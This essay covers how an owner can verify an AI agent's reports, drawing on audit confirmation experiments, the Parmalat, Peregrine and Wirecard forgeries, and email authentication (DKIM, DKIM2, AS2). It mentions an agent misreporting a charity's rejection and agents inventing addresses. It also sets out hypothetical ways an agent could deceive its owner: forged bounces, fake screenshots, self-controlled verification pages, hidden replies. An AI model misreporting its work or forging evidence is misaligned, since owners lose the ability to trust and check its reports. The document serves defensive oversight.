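An auditor who gets back a signed form cannot tell whether the customer checked the balance. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tested whether customers check by putting errors into the requests and counting how many people objected. The studies used paper letters, mostly about small personal debts, but they are still useful because they measured how often people report errors, which auditors otherwise have to guess.

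Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, used the charge accounts of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, where the average balance was $73. The letters asked customers to reply to a local accounting firm, so they looked like part of a real audit. Yeary selected 420 customers and kept 412 after removing bad addresses and two people who had learned of the experiment. Where the letter contained a wrong balance, it was 5% or 20% too high or too low. (For very small accounts, the minimum error was a dollar.)

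| Request | Customers | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct balance | 70 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Positive, wrong balance | 136 | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Blank form | 70 | 54% | 11% | 34% |
| Negative, wrong balance | 136 | 19% | 1% | 80% |

Fewer than half of the customers who were sent a wrong balance in a positive request objected to it, and almost a third agreed to a debt they did not have or to one smaller than their real debt. Customers were about as likely to report errors in their favor as errors against them. They noticed large overcharges more often than small ones (59% versus 38%).

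Reminders raised the response rate but produced less reliable answers. Among customers sent a wrong balance, 29% of those who answered the first letter confirmed the balance, compared with 63% of those who answered only after a reminder. People who need a second letter may be more inclined to sign anything to stop the letters. With blank forms, the share of wrong answers rose much less, from 16% to 21%, although only 14 customers answered the second letter.

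The comparison somewhat favors the positive requests, because Yeary sent no reminders or return envelopes for the negative ones. Without the reminders, the positive requests would have caught about 37% of the errors, still nearly twice as many as the negative requests.

Yeary also reviews four earlier experiments, by Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967), Sauls (1969), Hubbard and Bullington (1972) and Warren (1973). Together with Yeary's own, they give the following shares of errors that respondents reported:

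| Experiment | Respondents | Positive requests | Negative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer | Checking-account customers of a Minnesota bank | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls | Bank customers with loans | 43% | Not tested |
| Hubbard and Bullington | Customers of a fuel distributor | 51% (too high), 46% (too low) | 44% (too high), 35% (too low) |
| Warren | Members of a university credit union | 29% | 17% |
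| Yeary | Customers of a clothing store | 46% | 19% |

Davis, Neter and Palmer altered a code number on a bank statement, not the balance. Of the customers who got positive requests, 91% replied but only 59% reported the error, so about a third returned the form without mentioning it. That is close to Yeary's 31%. None of the bank customers in Sauls's experiment agreed to a wrong balance. Only 13 of the 30 people in the sample replied, but 13 careful replies in a row would be very unlikely if 40% of replies were careless, as in Yeary's experiment. The amount of money at stake may explain the difference. Sauls overstated loans by $120 on average, while Yeary's errors averaged less than $20 even in the groups with the larger ones. When Sauls ran a similar test on credit union members' deposit accounts, some of them did agree to wrong balances.

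In *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage surveyed practising auditors, whose estimates of the detection rates were 20 to 40 percentage points higher than those found in experiments.

We can also use the experiments to estimate roughly how strong each kind of answer is as evidence. Suppose, as in the refund example, that 90% of an agent's claims are true, and that counterparties behave like Yeary's customers.

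| What the checker gets | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a stated figure | 81% | 31% | 96% |
| Silence after a positive request | 19% | 23% | 88% |
| Silence after a negative request | At most 100% | 80% | At most 92% |
| Same figure on a blank form | 54% | 1% (assumed) | 99.8% |

The 1% is the chance that a respondent who does not know the agent's figure writes it down by mistake. Yeary did not measure this chance, but even if it were 5%, the probability would be 99%. The blank form does better because it gives a careless respondent no figure to agree with.

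Blank forms also produce false alarms. Of Yeary's customers, 11% filled in a wrong balance, which a checker would see as a contradiction. Out of 1,000 claims, about 168 would produce a figure different from the agent's, and in 103 of those cases the agent would be right. A single discrepancy on a blank form is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the claim false. An objection to a stated figure is stronger evidence, since none of the 70 customers who received a correct balance objected to it.

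Asking respondents to consult their records would probably prevent some of the blank-form errors. In a study by Maynes (1968) that Yeary also reviews, members of a credit union reported their savings. Of the respondents asked to consult their records, 85% came within 1% of the true balance, compared with 49% of those asked not to.

### An order for 40 units

An agent reports that a supplier accepted an order for 40 units, and the agent's owner chooses to check that order. The owner finds the supplier's order department on the supplier's website or in an old contract and writes to it directly.

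The agent should not supply the address that the checker writes to. If it invented the order, it could give the address of a mailbox it controls and write the confirmation itself. An honest agent can also supply a wrong address. The agents in the AI Village made up most of the addresses they wrote to, and a checker who used the same addresses would have assumed that the charities had received the requests and not answered. If an agent ordered from the wrong company, it would direct the checker to that company, which would truthfully confirm the order.

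The letter could ask "Is 40 correct?" or "How many units were ordered?" Suppose the supplier's system shows 14. A clerk who doesn't look it up can answer "yes" to the first question, and an independent company will then have confirmed a false claim. The second question would produce the same false confirmation only if the clerk came up with 40 without seeing it in the letter. The owner should leave out only the quantity, since the clerk needs the order number and date to find the order.

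Even the better question can fail if a clerk at the supplier answers it by copying the number from the agent's email asking for 40 units. That answer repeats the agent's request without confirming that anyone accepted it. The supplier might have accepted only 25 because it had no more in stock. The owner should therefore ask separately how many units the agent ordered, how many the supplier accepted, and when it accepted them.

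The counterparty's answer must reach the owner without passing through the agent. Many owners give their agents access to their email, which makes this harder. An agent that can read, delete or summarise the owner's messages is like a company that can override the auditor's intermediary. It could hide a reply, or misreport one, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the charity's rejection. An easy solution is to have replies sent to a mailbox that the agent cannot open.

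If the supplier answers "36", the owner looks for an explanation in documents that did not come from the agent, such as the supplier's order acknowledgement or delivery note. These may show, for example, that four units are on back order. If the supplier does not answer, the owner can try again and then check the order in the supplier's customer portal, using a read-only login that the supplier issued to the owner, not the agent. A later delivery of 40 units would also be good evidence, but it would come too late to prevent a mistake.

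The supplier would also rather sell 40 units than 25, so the owner should be more sceptical when its answer makes the order larger than when it makes the order smaller. However, a business that has to ship the goods has more reason to check its records than a shop customer with a $73 balance. If software answers by looking up the order in a database, Yeary's rates of careless agreement may not apply at all.

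Asking the supplier "Which orders did you receive from us in March?" would also help. An agent whose connection timed out might have sent the same order twice and reported it once. If the letter asked only about the reported order number, the supplier would confirm 40 units, and the owner would find out about the other 40 when they arrived. Auditors similarly consider asking a bank about loans and guarantees as well as the cash balance.

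## Forged confirmations at Parmalat, Peregrine and Wirecard

At Parmalat, Peregrine Financial and Wirecard, auditors relied on documents that appeared to confirm large cash balances, but most of the money did not exist. In each case, the documents came from someone other than the bank that was supposed to hold the money.

### Parmalat: an account that did not exist

The 2002 financial statements of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, included €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in cash and securities. These assets were supposedly in a Bank of America account in New York held by Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The SEC (2003) alleged that the account did not exist and that Bonlat's auditors had certified its financial statements on the basis of a forged confirmation.

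Parmalat hid losses by recording fictitious sales of assets to Bonlat. Bonlat then needed assets to balance what it owed, so Parmalat's managers invented those too. Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures* (2005) describes one invented sale, of 300,000 tons of powdered milk to a Cuban state importer for $620 million. Parmalat's finance chief, Fausto Tonna, later said it would have given every Cuban 60 gallons of milk. The sale supposedly went through a Singapore company whose chief executive, on paper, was Parmalat's switchboard operator, who knew nothing about it.

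The managers also invented a bank account to explain where the proceeds of such sales were held. Tonna said they picked Bank of America at random and made the documents with a scanner, a computer and a printer. According to the SEC's amended complaint, he also admitted fabricating Bonlat's books and account statements.

The forged confirmation was dated 6 March 2003. Grant Thornton, Bonlat's auditor, obtained it during the audit and accepted it. The error then reached the accounts of the whole group, because Parmalat's main auditor, Deloitte, relied heavily on Grant Thornton's work. Italian law had forced Parmalat to replace Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton continued to audit most of the offshore subsidiaries.

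Some Parmalat executives testified that Grant Thornton partners knew about the fraud and had helped to set up Bonlat. If so, a better confirmation procedure would not have helped, because the auditors were taking part in the fraud. A Milan court later fined Grant Thornton's former Italian affiliate €240,000, according to *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011), a judgment of the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest criminal court. The Milan court also sentenced Parmalat's founder, Calisto Tanzi, to ten years in prison in 2008, partly for false audit reports, and an appeal court upheld his conviction in 2010.

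Investors had become suspicious because Parmalat kept borrowing despite reporting so much cash. Consob, the Italian securities regulator, questioned the company several times, and in September 2003 it asked for documents about the money at Bank of America. Parmalat reassured it again in November. Consob then pressed Grant Thornton to ask the bank.

Grant Thornton asked the bank about Bonlat's account nine months after the forged letter of 6 March had appeared to confirm it. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the letter was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. By then, Tanzi's son had told financial advisers in New York that the cash was not there.

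Accounts differ on when the bank replied. *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports Parmalat's statement that the reply came on 17 December, and the Corte di Cassazione gives the same date, but Storelli at one point gives 9 December. Parmalat disclosed the shortfall on 19 December. The €3.95 billion is the sum in the forged document. When the SEC settled with Parmalat in 2004, it alleged that the group had overstated its cash and securities at the end of 2002 by at least €2.4 billion.

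An Italian parliamentary inquiry (Senato della Repubblica, *Sui rapporti tra il sistema delle imprese, i mercati finanziari*, 2004) blamed people inside Parmalat for forging the documents. It also blamed ineffective internal and external controls for letting the fraud continue, but left open whether those responsible for the controls had been negligent or complicit.

### Peregrine: a letter to the wrong address

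Peregrine Financial Group was an American futures broker that held money for its customers. Unlike Bonlat, it had a real account at the bank it named, U.S. Bank, but the balance was far too small. In an audit in July 2012, Peregrine claimed to hold more than $220 million of customers' money and actually held about $5.1 million, according to Legal Newsline's *CFTC alleges fraud on part of Peregrine Financial*. (The CFTC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, is the US futures regulator.)

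Peregrine's owner and chief executive, Russell Wasendorf, forged bank documents for nearly 20 years. In a signed statement described in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, he said he used Photoshop, Excel, scanners and printers, and also learned to forge online bank statements.

A letter to the bank would have exposed Wasendorf's forged statements. According to a complaint by the CFTC (2013), he rented a post office box in Cedar Falls, Iowa, to intercept mail meant for U.S. Bank. Finance Magnates' *US authorities ban PFG auditor permanently one year after firm failure* reports that the auditor let Peregrine's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and choose the recipient. The staff gave her the request and an envelope, and she sent the request to the box. Wasendorf filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and replied.

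The auditor sent the request herself, as the rules on confirmation require. This protected the letter in transit, but it went to a box that belonged to the man whose figures she was checking. The CFTC (2013) permanently barred her from practising before it as an accountant and made her give up her right to be paid for the 2011 audit.

Wasendorf also used the box to intercept letters from the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, so a second check added little. Suppose, for illustration, that a false balance has a 5% chance of getting past one letter. It would have only a 0.25% chance of getting past two letters sent to independently chosen addresses. If both letters go to the same false address, the chance remains 5%, because a balance that gets past the first letter also gets past the second.

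In 2012 the NFA began to send its requests electronically, through an intermediary, instead of to a postal address, so Wasendorf could no longer intercept them. In July he left his signed statement and attempted suicide. He confessed as the new procedure was taking effect, so it seems to have ended the fraud mainly by making discovery imminent. The CFTC (2012) announced its complaint against him and Peregrine on 10 July. By then, he had defrauded more than 24,000 customers. U.S. Bank could have corrected the balance if any of the letters had reached it.

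### Wirecard: a trustee in between

Wirecard was a German payments company and one of the country's largest listed firms. On 18 June 2020 it announced that its auditor, EY, could not obtain sufficient evidence of €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. A trustee supposedly held the money for Wirecard in trust accounts at banks in Asia. Wirecard said the accounts served as security for payments that partner companies processed for it.

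This arrangement placed a trustee between the auditor and the bank. For several years, the money was supposedly at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not checked directly with that bank between 2016 and 2018, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate allegations against it, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the trust balances.

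By then Wirecard had a new trustee in Manila, and the documents placed the money at two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. When EY's enquiries reached the banks, both said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a client. The Philippine central bank said that the money had not entered the country's financial system. On 22 June, Wirecard conceded that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

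The banks' statement that Wirecard was not a client would have proved little by itself. A trust account is normally in the trustee's name, so a bank could truthfully say it had no such client even if it held the money. The banks also said that the documents were false, which was much stronger evidence because the claimed balances were based on those documents. Anyone who asks a bank about money in trust needs to give it the trustee's name and the account number, and usually needs the trustee's permission for the bank to answer.

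In April 2023, the German audit regulator APAS found that EY had breached its professional duties in its Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. In February 2025, the Bavarian Supreme Court ruled that investors could not pursue their claims over EY's audit opinions in a collective test case against Wirecard's managers and auditor. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether EY was liable.

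### Four ways a confirmation fails

None of these frauds involved an AI agent. The comparisons with agents below are analysis, and the examples are invented.

Parmalat's managers could imitate a letter from Bank of America because a forger can scan a letterhead and a handwritten signature from a genuine letter and put any text between them. They could not have moved a digital signature onto new text. Digitally signed bank documents would therefore have stopped the forgeries at Parmalat and Peregrine, but only if the auditors had insisted on them, because otherwise a forger could have sent an unsigned letter.

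A screenshot that an agent supplies as evidence of a payment has the same weakness as Wasendorf's forged online statements, which fooled people with images of bank records. If the agent can write code, it can build a page that looks like the bank's and take a picture of it. A picture of a page marked "signature verified" doesn't help, because the owner can't verify a signature from a picture. She needs the signed record itself or her own access to the account.

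A digital signature would have helped Peregrine's auditor only if she had obtained U.S. Bank's public key independently of Peregrine. If Peregrine's staff had supplied the key along with the false address, Wasendorf could have generated a key pair, kept the private key and passed off the public one as the bank's. His signature on the false balance would then have verified. If the auditor had instead taken the key from the bank's website, that signature would have failed the check.

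The earlier advice not to use a contact address supplied by the agent therefore also applies to keys and links. Suppose an agent says it has paid a supplier and attaches a signed receipt with a link to a page for verifying it. If the agent controls the page, it can make the page show a green tick for a forged receipt. Even an honest agent could have copied the link from a fraudulent email. The owner can avoid both problems by finding the supplier's key or verification page herself.

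Wirecard's trustee did not hold the money himself. If he had signed every confirmation with his own key, the valid signatures would have proved to EY that he made the statements, but not that a bank held the money. He could even have signed a false confirmation in good faith if he had relied on forged bank statements. To find out about the money, an auditor has to ask the bank that keeps the account.

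For an agent, the intermediary might be a travel website. The agent reports that it has booked a hotel, and the website confirms this with a valid signature. The signature shows that the website issued the confirmation, but the hotel may never have received the booking. The same problem arises when an agent hands a payment to a second agent and forwards the second agent's message that the payment is complete. The second agent may know no more about the bank's ledger than the first, so the owner has two self-reports and no record from the bank.

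A colluding bank employee who is authorized to sign for the bank can sign a false balance, and a digital signature will make it look authentic. The signature may help after the fraud is discovered, because the bank cannot easily blame an outside forger. To prevent the lie, the checker needs evidence that the employee cannot change, such as read-only access to the bank's ledger or a confirmation that the bank's software generates directly from it. If the whole bank is colluding, these measures also fail, and the checker needs a source outside the bank.

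Collusion between agents may not require a plan to deceive. If a purchasing agent asks a supplier's customer-service chatbot to "please confirm the order for 40 units", the chatbot might agree without checking, and the supplier's system might sign the message automatically. The purchasing agent's owner would then have a validly signed message from the real supplier confirming a false figure.

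## Email signatures, server replies and bounce messages

AI agents often order from suppliers by email. Suppose an agent writes from purchasing@buyer.example to orders@supplier.example, asks for 40 units at $12 each, and later tells its owner that the supplier agreed. Two mail servers and perhaps one person handled that order, and each may have left a record.

### From the sent folder to the supplier's server

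The copy in the agent's sent folder is the weakest of these records. The agent's mail program puts it there, and software with ordinary access to a mailbox can usually save a message in that folder without sending it. An owner who finds the order there has little more evidence that it was sent than the agent's own report.

To send the order, the agent's program passes it to the operator's mail server, which looks up the supplier's mail server and connects to it using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The sending server gives the sender's address (MAIL FROM), then the recipient's address (RCPT TO), then the message. These two addresses make up the envelope, and they can differ from the From and To lines shown at the top of an email. The supplier's server answers each step with a three-digit code. A code beginning with 2 means the server accepts, 4 means the sending server should try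 again later, and 5 means the server refuses.

The important code is the 250 that follows the complete message. With it, the supplier's server takes responsibility for delivering the message or reporting a failure. An earlier 250, after RCPT TO, accepts only the address, and the server may still refuse the message. Even after accepting the message, the server may file the order as spam, forward it or lose it. Some servers accept mail for every address at their domain, so the 250 may not show that the orders@ mailbox exists, and it doesn't show that anyone read the order.

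The supplier's server issues this code unsigned, and only the sending server receives it, so the checker sees it as a line in the sending server's log. If the operator runs that server, the checker has to trust the operator's record of the reply. A log kept by an outside mail provider is better evidence, because neither the agent nor the operator can easily edit it. The supplier's server normally logs the same exchange, and many servers add a reference number after the 250. With that number, the owner can ask the supplier's administrator to look up the message.

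### Bounces, silence and read receipts

If the supplier's server accepts the order email and then can't deliver it, it should send back a bounce message (a delivery status notification). The bounce contains an explanation for people, a status code for software, and the original message or its headers (such as From, To, Subject and Date). If the supplier's server refuses the email during the connection, the sending server usually writes the bounce, so a bounce in the agent's mailbox may come from the operator's own server.

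Bounces go to the MAIL FROM address, which may not be the mailbox the agent uses, so the owner needs to know where to look. They are also easy to fake, because today's bounces need no signature. An agent that forgot to place an order could write a bounce and blame the supplier's server. Even a genuine bounce doesn't prove that the agent sent anything, since spammers put other people's addresses in MAIL FROM and those people get the bounces. To check, the owner can compare the message identifier in the returned copy with the sending server's log.

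The lack of a bounce is stronger evidence that an address was right when bounces reliably reach the owner. In an example with invented numbers, an agent guesses addresses, as the agents in the AI Village did, and half of its guesses are wrong. If the owner sees a bounce for 90% of wrong addresses and never for right ones, the lack of a bounce raises the probability that an address was right from 50% to 91%. If she sees bounces for only half of the wrong addresses, because some servers silently discard mail and the agent deletes bounces when it tidies its mailbox, the probability rises only to 67%. A sending server may also keep retrying for several days before it gives up, so it is too early to claim delivery a minute after sending.

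Some mail programs send a read receipt when the recipient opens a message. Many programs never offer to send one, the recipient can often decline, and opening a message doesn't prove that anyone read it. Some senders instead hide a tiny image in the email and record when the recipient's program loads it. The sender keeps this record, and some mail services load images even if nobody opens the message. A reply that discusses the order is much better evidence that somebody read the email, provided the owner can tell where the reply came from.

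### How a domain signs an email

Most large mail services sign outgoing email using DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the standard that defines it, lets an organisation use its domain name to claim "some responsibility" for a message. If the supplier's server signs a reply, it works as follows:

1. The server chooses which headers to sign. It must include From, and it usually includes To, Subject and Date.
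2. It puts the headers and body into a standard form, so that small changes in spacing need not break the signature, and computes a hash of the body.
3. It creates a new header, DKIM-Signature, which contains the domain supplier.example, the name of the key (the selector), the list of signed headers and the body hash.
4. It hashes the chosen headers together with this new header, signs the result with the domain's private key, and adds the signature to the new header.
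5. The recipient's server fetches the public key from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. If the selector is "march", the key is at march.\_domainkey.supplier.example. The server then repeats the two hashes and checks the signature.

The server signs H(h, f, H(B)), where h is the chosen headers, f is the rest of the DKIM-Signature header, B is the body and H is the hash function. Changing "14 units" to "40 units" in the body changes H(B), so the signature no longer verifies.

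Peregrine's auditor would have needed to get the supplier's key independently. DKIM makes this easy because the checker's software fetches the key from the supplier's own domain, without help from the agent or a certificate authority. The checker still has to know the supplier's real domain, and anyone who takes control of that domain's DNS entries can publish their own key.

### Whose signature is it?

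A DKIM signature on the agent's order comes from buyer.example, the agent's own side. It shows that the operator's server handled the text, but not that the supplier received it. DKIM doesn't cover the envelope, so the agent could put orders@supplier.example in the To line and its own address in the envelope. The message would then come back to the agent with a valid signature.

That signature is more useful to the recipient. If a real agent told a customer her internal risk level and then denied doing so, as in the refund test, she could show anyone a copy signed by the company's domain, and the company could not easily claim she had typed it herself.

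The supplier's signature on its reply gives the owner evidence from the counterparty. Suppose a clerk writes "Fine, go ahead" above a quotation of the agent's order. The supplier's server signs the whole body, including the quotation, so the signature fixes the terms as they appeared in the clerk's reply. Without the quotation, the signed reply would not show what the clerk had approved. The signature also covers an attached price list, because the attachment is part of the body. If the body only links to a price list, the signature covers the link but not the page behind it, which the supplier can change at any time.

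The owner should run the check on the original message, not on a forwarded copy or a screenshot. She should also look at which domain signed it because, as Crocker and colleagues explain, that domain does not have to match any address in the message. An agent could write a reply that appears to come from orders@supplier.example and have buyer.example sign it, and a program that reports only "valid signature" would not show the mismatch. Mail servers often record the result of their check in another header, but DKIM does not protect that header from changes, so an agent could add "dkim=pass" to a forgery.

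### Gaps in what the signature covers

A signature from supplier.example identifies the domain but not the person who sent the message. It could cover a message from the sales director, a temporary employee, the out-of-office system or a chatbot. Whether one employee can send mail in another's name depends on how the supplier has set up its server. A domain's owner can also delegate signing to outside firms, such as advertising providers. If the supplier uses a Gmail address, the signature shows only that Google's servers signed the message, and an agent could open its own Gmail account under a similar name.

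Headers outside the signed list can change without breaking the signature. If the list omits Subject, an agent could change "Quote for 14 units" to "Quote for 40 units". Even if Subject is listed, somebody may be able to add a second Subject line above the signed one, and some mail programs will display the added line instead. The signing server can prevent this by listing Subject once more than it appears, so that adding another line breaks the signature.

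DKIM also has an optional body-length tag, which limits the signature to the first part of the body so that mailing lists can add a footer. Anyone else can add text too. If the signature covers only "We accept your order for 40 units", an agent could append "and will deliver free of charge" and the check would still succeed. A checker who finds this tag should rely only on the text within the stated length.

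An agent can also replay an old reply, for example by presenting a "We accept your order" email from March as the answer to a new order in June. A signed date or an order number in the text usually reveals this.

Anyone who steals the supplier's private key can sign replies in its name until the supplier withdraws the key. Organisations often replace their keys to limit this danger. Once they remove an old public key from the DNS, genuine messages signed with it no longer verify by the normal method. A failed check on an old email is therefore weak evidence of forgery. The same is true if a mailing list changed the text. An owner who may need the evidence later should check the reply when it arrives and keep the original message and the public key.

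### The Podesta emails

In October 2016, WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. One suggested that the Democratic politician Donna Brazile had given the campaign early access to debate questions. Brazile suggested somebody had doctored the email. Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) pointed out that the campaign's domain, hillaryclinton.com, used DKIM, so anyone could check whether the email had been altered.

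Robert Graham, the founder of Errata Security, checked the email with widely available software and found the signature valid. "It took less than five minutes," he said in Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, also reported valid signatures on a couple of the leaked messages, including one about the choice of Tim Kaine as Clinton's running mate. Levine thought even a state would find such signatures "pretty hard" to modify.

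The signed email was a reply from Jennifer Palmieri, the campaign's communications director, with Brazile's message quoted below it. The signature came from Palmieri's domain, not Brazile's, and showed that the campaign's server had sent the reply with that quotation in it. WikiLeaks or the hackers could not have altered it afterwards unless they had the private key. Palmieri could have changed Brazile's words before replying, though it is hard to see why she would have. A supplier's reply that quotes an agent's order has the same structure, and the owner can compare the quotation with the copy on the operator's server.

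Many of the emails had no signature to check. In a second post, quoted in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Baker, 2016), Graham wrote that "most of the rest" could be verified. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, found that about half of 23,000 messages came from mail programs that did not use DKIM, at least at the time, and so could not be assessed either way. It was also impossible to tell from the signatures whether the leakers had held back other emails.

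DKIM signatures can remain useful for years. In 2020, Graham checked the DKIM signature on a 2015 email in which an adviser to the board of the energy company Burisma thanked Hunter Biden for the opportunity to meet his father, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cybersecurity expert says Hunter Biden email about former VP meeting Burisma official*. (The newspaper wrote that he used a private key on Google's servers, but checking a signature requires only the public key.) The signature supports the email's text and date, but it can't show that the meeting took place.

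### Should old signatures stop working?

DKIM's designers didn't intend it to authenticate old mail. Crocker and colleagues write that "message archiving is not a design goal". When the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, first chartered the DKIM group, it excluded signatures meant to last beyond a message's transit, which it estimated would take a few days at most.

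Some cryptographers regard the lasting proof that email signatures provide as a danger. Specter, Park and Green point out in *KeyForge* that an attacker who breaks into a mailbox can prove to strangers that the stolen messages are genuine. This makes the messages more valuable to buyers and blackmailers. *KeyForge* proposes a new kind of signature that becomes forgeable after a time.

Matthew Green, one of the three, has also proposed a remedy that works with existing DKIM. According to Willison's summary in *Ok Google*, Green wants providers such as Gmail to change their DKIM keys frequently and publish each old private key. Anyone could then forge a validly signed email from the period of the old key, so the victim of a leak could plausibly deny that a real email was authentic. Spam filtering would still work, because filters check a message when it arrives, while the key is still secret.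 diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, released a tool that lets administrators automate both steps.

The Podesta case shows a drawback of this proposal. If the campaign had published its old keys before the leak, a valid signature would not have rebutted Brazile's suggestion that the email was doctored, and readers would have had to judge it by other means. Supporters can answer that most people whose email is stolen are not politicians who owe the public an explanation, and that an anti-spam measure has little reason to create permanent proof of what everyone wrote. Some leaks would also remain hard to deny, because people may believe an unsigned email for other reasons, and a signature is still evidence if an outside timestamp shows that the signed message existed before the key became public.

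For a checker, publishing a private key has much the same effect as giving everyone a MAC's shared key, because anyone can then produce a valid signature. If the supplier publishes its March key in April, an agent can write a reply dated 20 March, sign it with that key and present it in May. The owner can protect herself by checking replies as they arrive. To convince somebody else later, she could have an independent service timestamp the signed reply while the key is still secret.

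### DKIM2: signed envelopes and signed bounces

The IETF's work on a successor to DKIM has been slow. The DKIM group closed in January 2024 "without coming to consensus on even its first deliverable" (group history in IETF, *Domain Keys Identified Mail (dkim)*). It restarted in February 2025 and planned to submit all its documents for approval by the end of that year. It missed that date, and the call for the group to adopt the main specification ran until 16 March 2026 (IETF, 2026). *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) was still a draft in its version of 1 November 2026.

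DKIM2 signs the envelope, which is the main change for a checker. The signing server records the MAIL FROM and RCPT TO addresses in its signature, and the receiving server compares them with the addresses used in the connection. If an agent put the supplier's name in the To line but sent the order to itself, the signature would contain the agent's own address as the recipient. Servers that forward the message normally add their own signatures, which form a chain from the sender to the final recipient. But the outgoing signature still comes from the agent's side, so a dishonest operator could sign a message with the supplier's address in the envelope and never transmit it.

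DKIM2 also closes several of DKIM's gaps. It signs nearly all headers and has no body-length tag. A server that changes a message must record the change, usually in enough detail for the recipient to undo it. A message fails the check if any signature was more than 14 days old when the server accepted it, so an agent could not email March's acceptance to its owner again in June and have it pass as new mail. The signing domain must match the domain in the From line, which would expose a reply that claims to come from the supplier but is signed by buyer.example. This matching rule is recent. The IETF's *DKIM2 Open Issues* (2026), slides for a July meeting, still listed it as a point for discussion.

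The draft by Clayton and colleagues would make bounces much better evidence. A server that accepts a message and later reports a failure must sign the bounce with a domain that matches a recipient of the failed message. The system that receives the bounce should check that it sent the returned message and that nobody has altered the message. An agent could still delete a bounce from supplier.example, but it could not forge one without the supplier's key. If the supplier's server had forwarded the order, the bounce would pass back through the same servers, and each would remove the details of where it had sent the message. The owner would learn that delivery had failed but perhaps not at which mailbox.

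Many failures would still produce no signed record. The draft advises servers to refuse unwanted or badly signed mail while the connection is open, and the refusal is an ordinary SMTP code that only the sending server receives. The draft also provides no signed receipt for a message that arrives. A sender can request "feedback" on how the recipient's side handled a message, but the draft does not define its contents. Certified email services do issue delivery receipts.

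DKIM2 would not change the dispute over deniability, because it uses the same kind of keys as DKIM and stores them in the same place.

### Sent, delivered, read, agreed

The table applies to ordinary email in 2026 and assumes that the owner checks the signatures herself.

| Agent's claim | Records that support it | Records that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "I sent the order" | Sending server's log showing the supplier's address and a 250 after the message; better, the supplier's own copy. A copy in the sent folder adds almost nothing | A complete sending log with no such message |
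| "It was delivered" | The supplier's confirmation that the order is in its mailbox, or a signed reply that quotes it. A 250 shows only that a server accepted it | A final refusal (a code beginning with 5) in the sending log, or a genuine bounce for that message and address |
| "They read it" | A signed reply that discusses the order, if a person wrote it. A read receipt is weak support | The recipient's statement that nobody has opened it. Silence refutes nothing |
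| "They agreed to 40 units at $12" | A reply signed by the supplier's domain that states or quotes those terms and accepts them | A signed reply that declines, or that accepts only 25 units |

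## Signed delivery receipts in business messaging and certified email

DKIM signs the mail a supplier sends, but does not provide signed receipts for the mail the supplier receives. Two established systems, AS2 and PEC, do provide them. In AS2, which companies use to exchange orders and invoices, the recipient's software signs a receipt for each message. In PEC (*posta elettronica certificata*), Italy's certified email, the mail providers sign the receipts.

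### How an AS2 receipt works

Companies that trade a lot often let their computers exchange orders, invoices and shipping notices in standard formats, a practice called electronic data interchange (EDI). Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP, Applicability Statement 2 (AS2)*, specify how to do this over the web. Suppose the agent's order for 40 units at $12 each goes to the supplier through AS2 with every protection turned on:

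1. The operator's software computes a hash of the order, signs the order with the operator's private key, encrypts it and asks for a signed receipt. It keeps a copy of the order, its message identifier and the hash.
2. The supplier's software decrypts the order, verifies the operator's signature and computes its own hash of what it received.
3. The supplier's software puts this hash, the message identifier and a status such as "processed" into a receipt, signs the receipt with the supplier's private key and returns it.
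4. The operator's software verifies the signature with the supplier's public key and compares the returned hash with the one it kept.

The last step tests whether the sent order m and the received order m′ have the same hash, H(m) = H(m′). With a sound hash function, nobody can find two different orders with the same hash, so a match in a validly signed receipt proves that the supplier's system received exactly the order that the operator's software hashed.

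The agent's owner can detect an altered copy of the order by repeating the last step herself. She needs both the order and the receipt, because the receipt contains only the hash. She should take the supplier's public key from the certificate the supplier provided when the companies began trading, not from the agent.

If the operator didn't sign the order, the receipt shows that the supplier received it but not who sent it. Moberg and Drummond therefore recommend signing both the order and the receipt. They recommend the hash function SHA-1 and also allow MD5, but both are out of date because researchers have since made pairs of different files that share a hash under each. A dishonest operator could in principle prepare two such orders, send one and present the receipt with the other. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

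A "processed" receipt doesn't mean the supplier accepted the order. A sample receipt in the standard includes a warning that the supplier's order software may not have received the data, and that the data may not be in the right format. The supplier normally accepts an order in a separate EDI document, the purchase order acknowledgement. If the supplier signs this document and sends it through AS2, the owner has the supplier's signature on the quantity and price.

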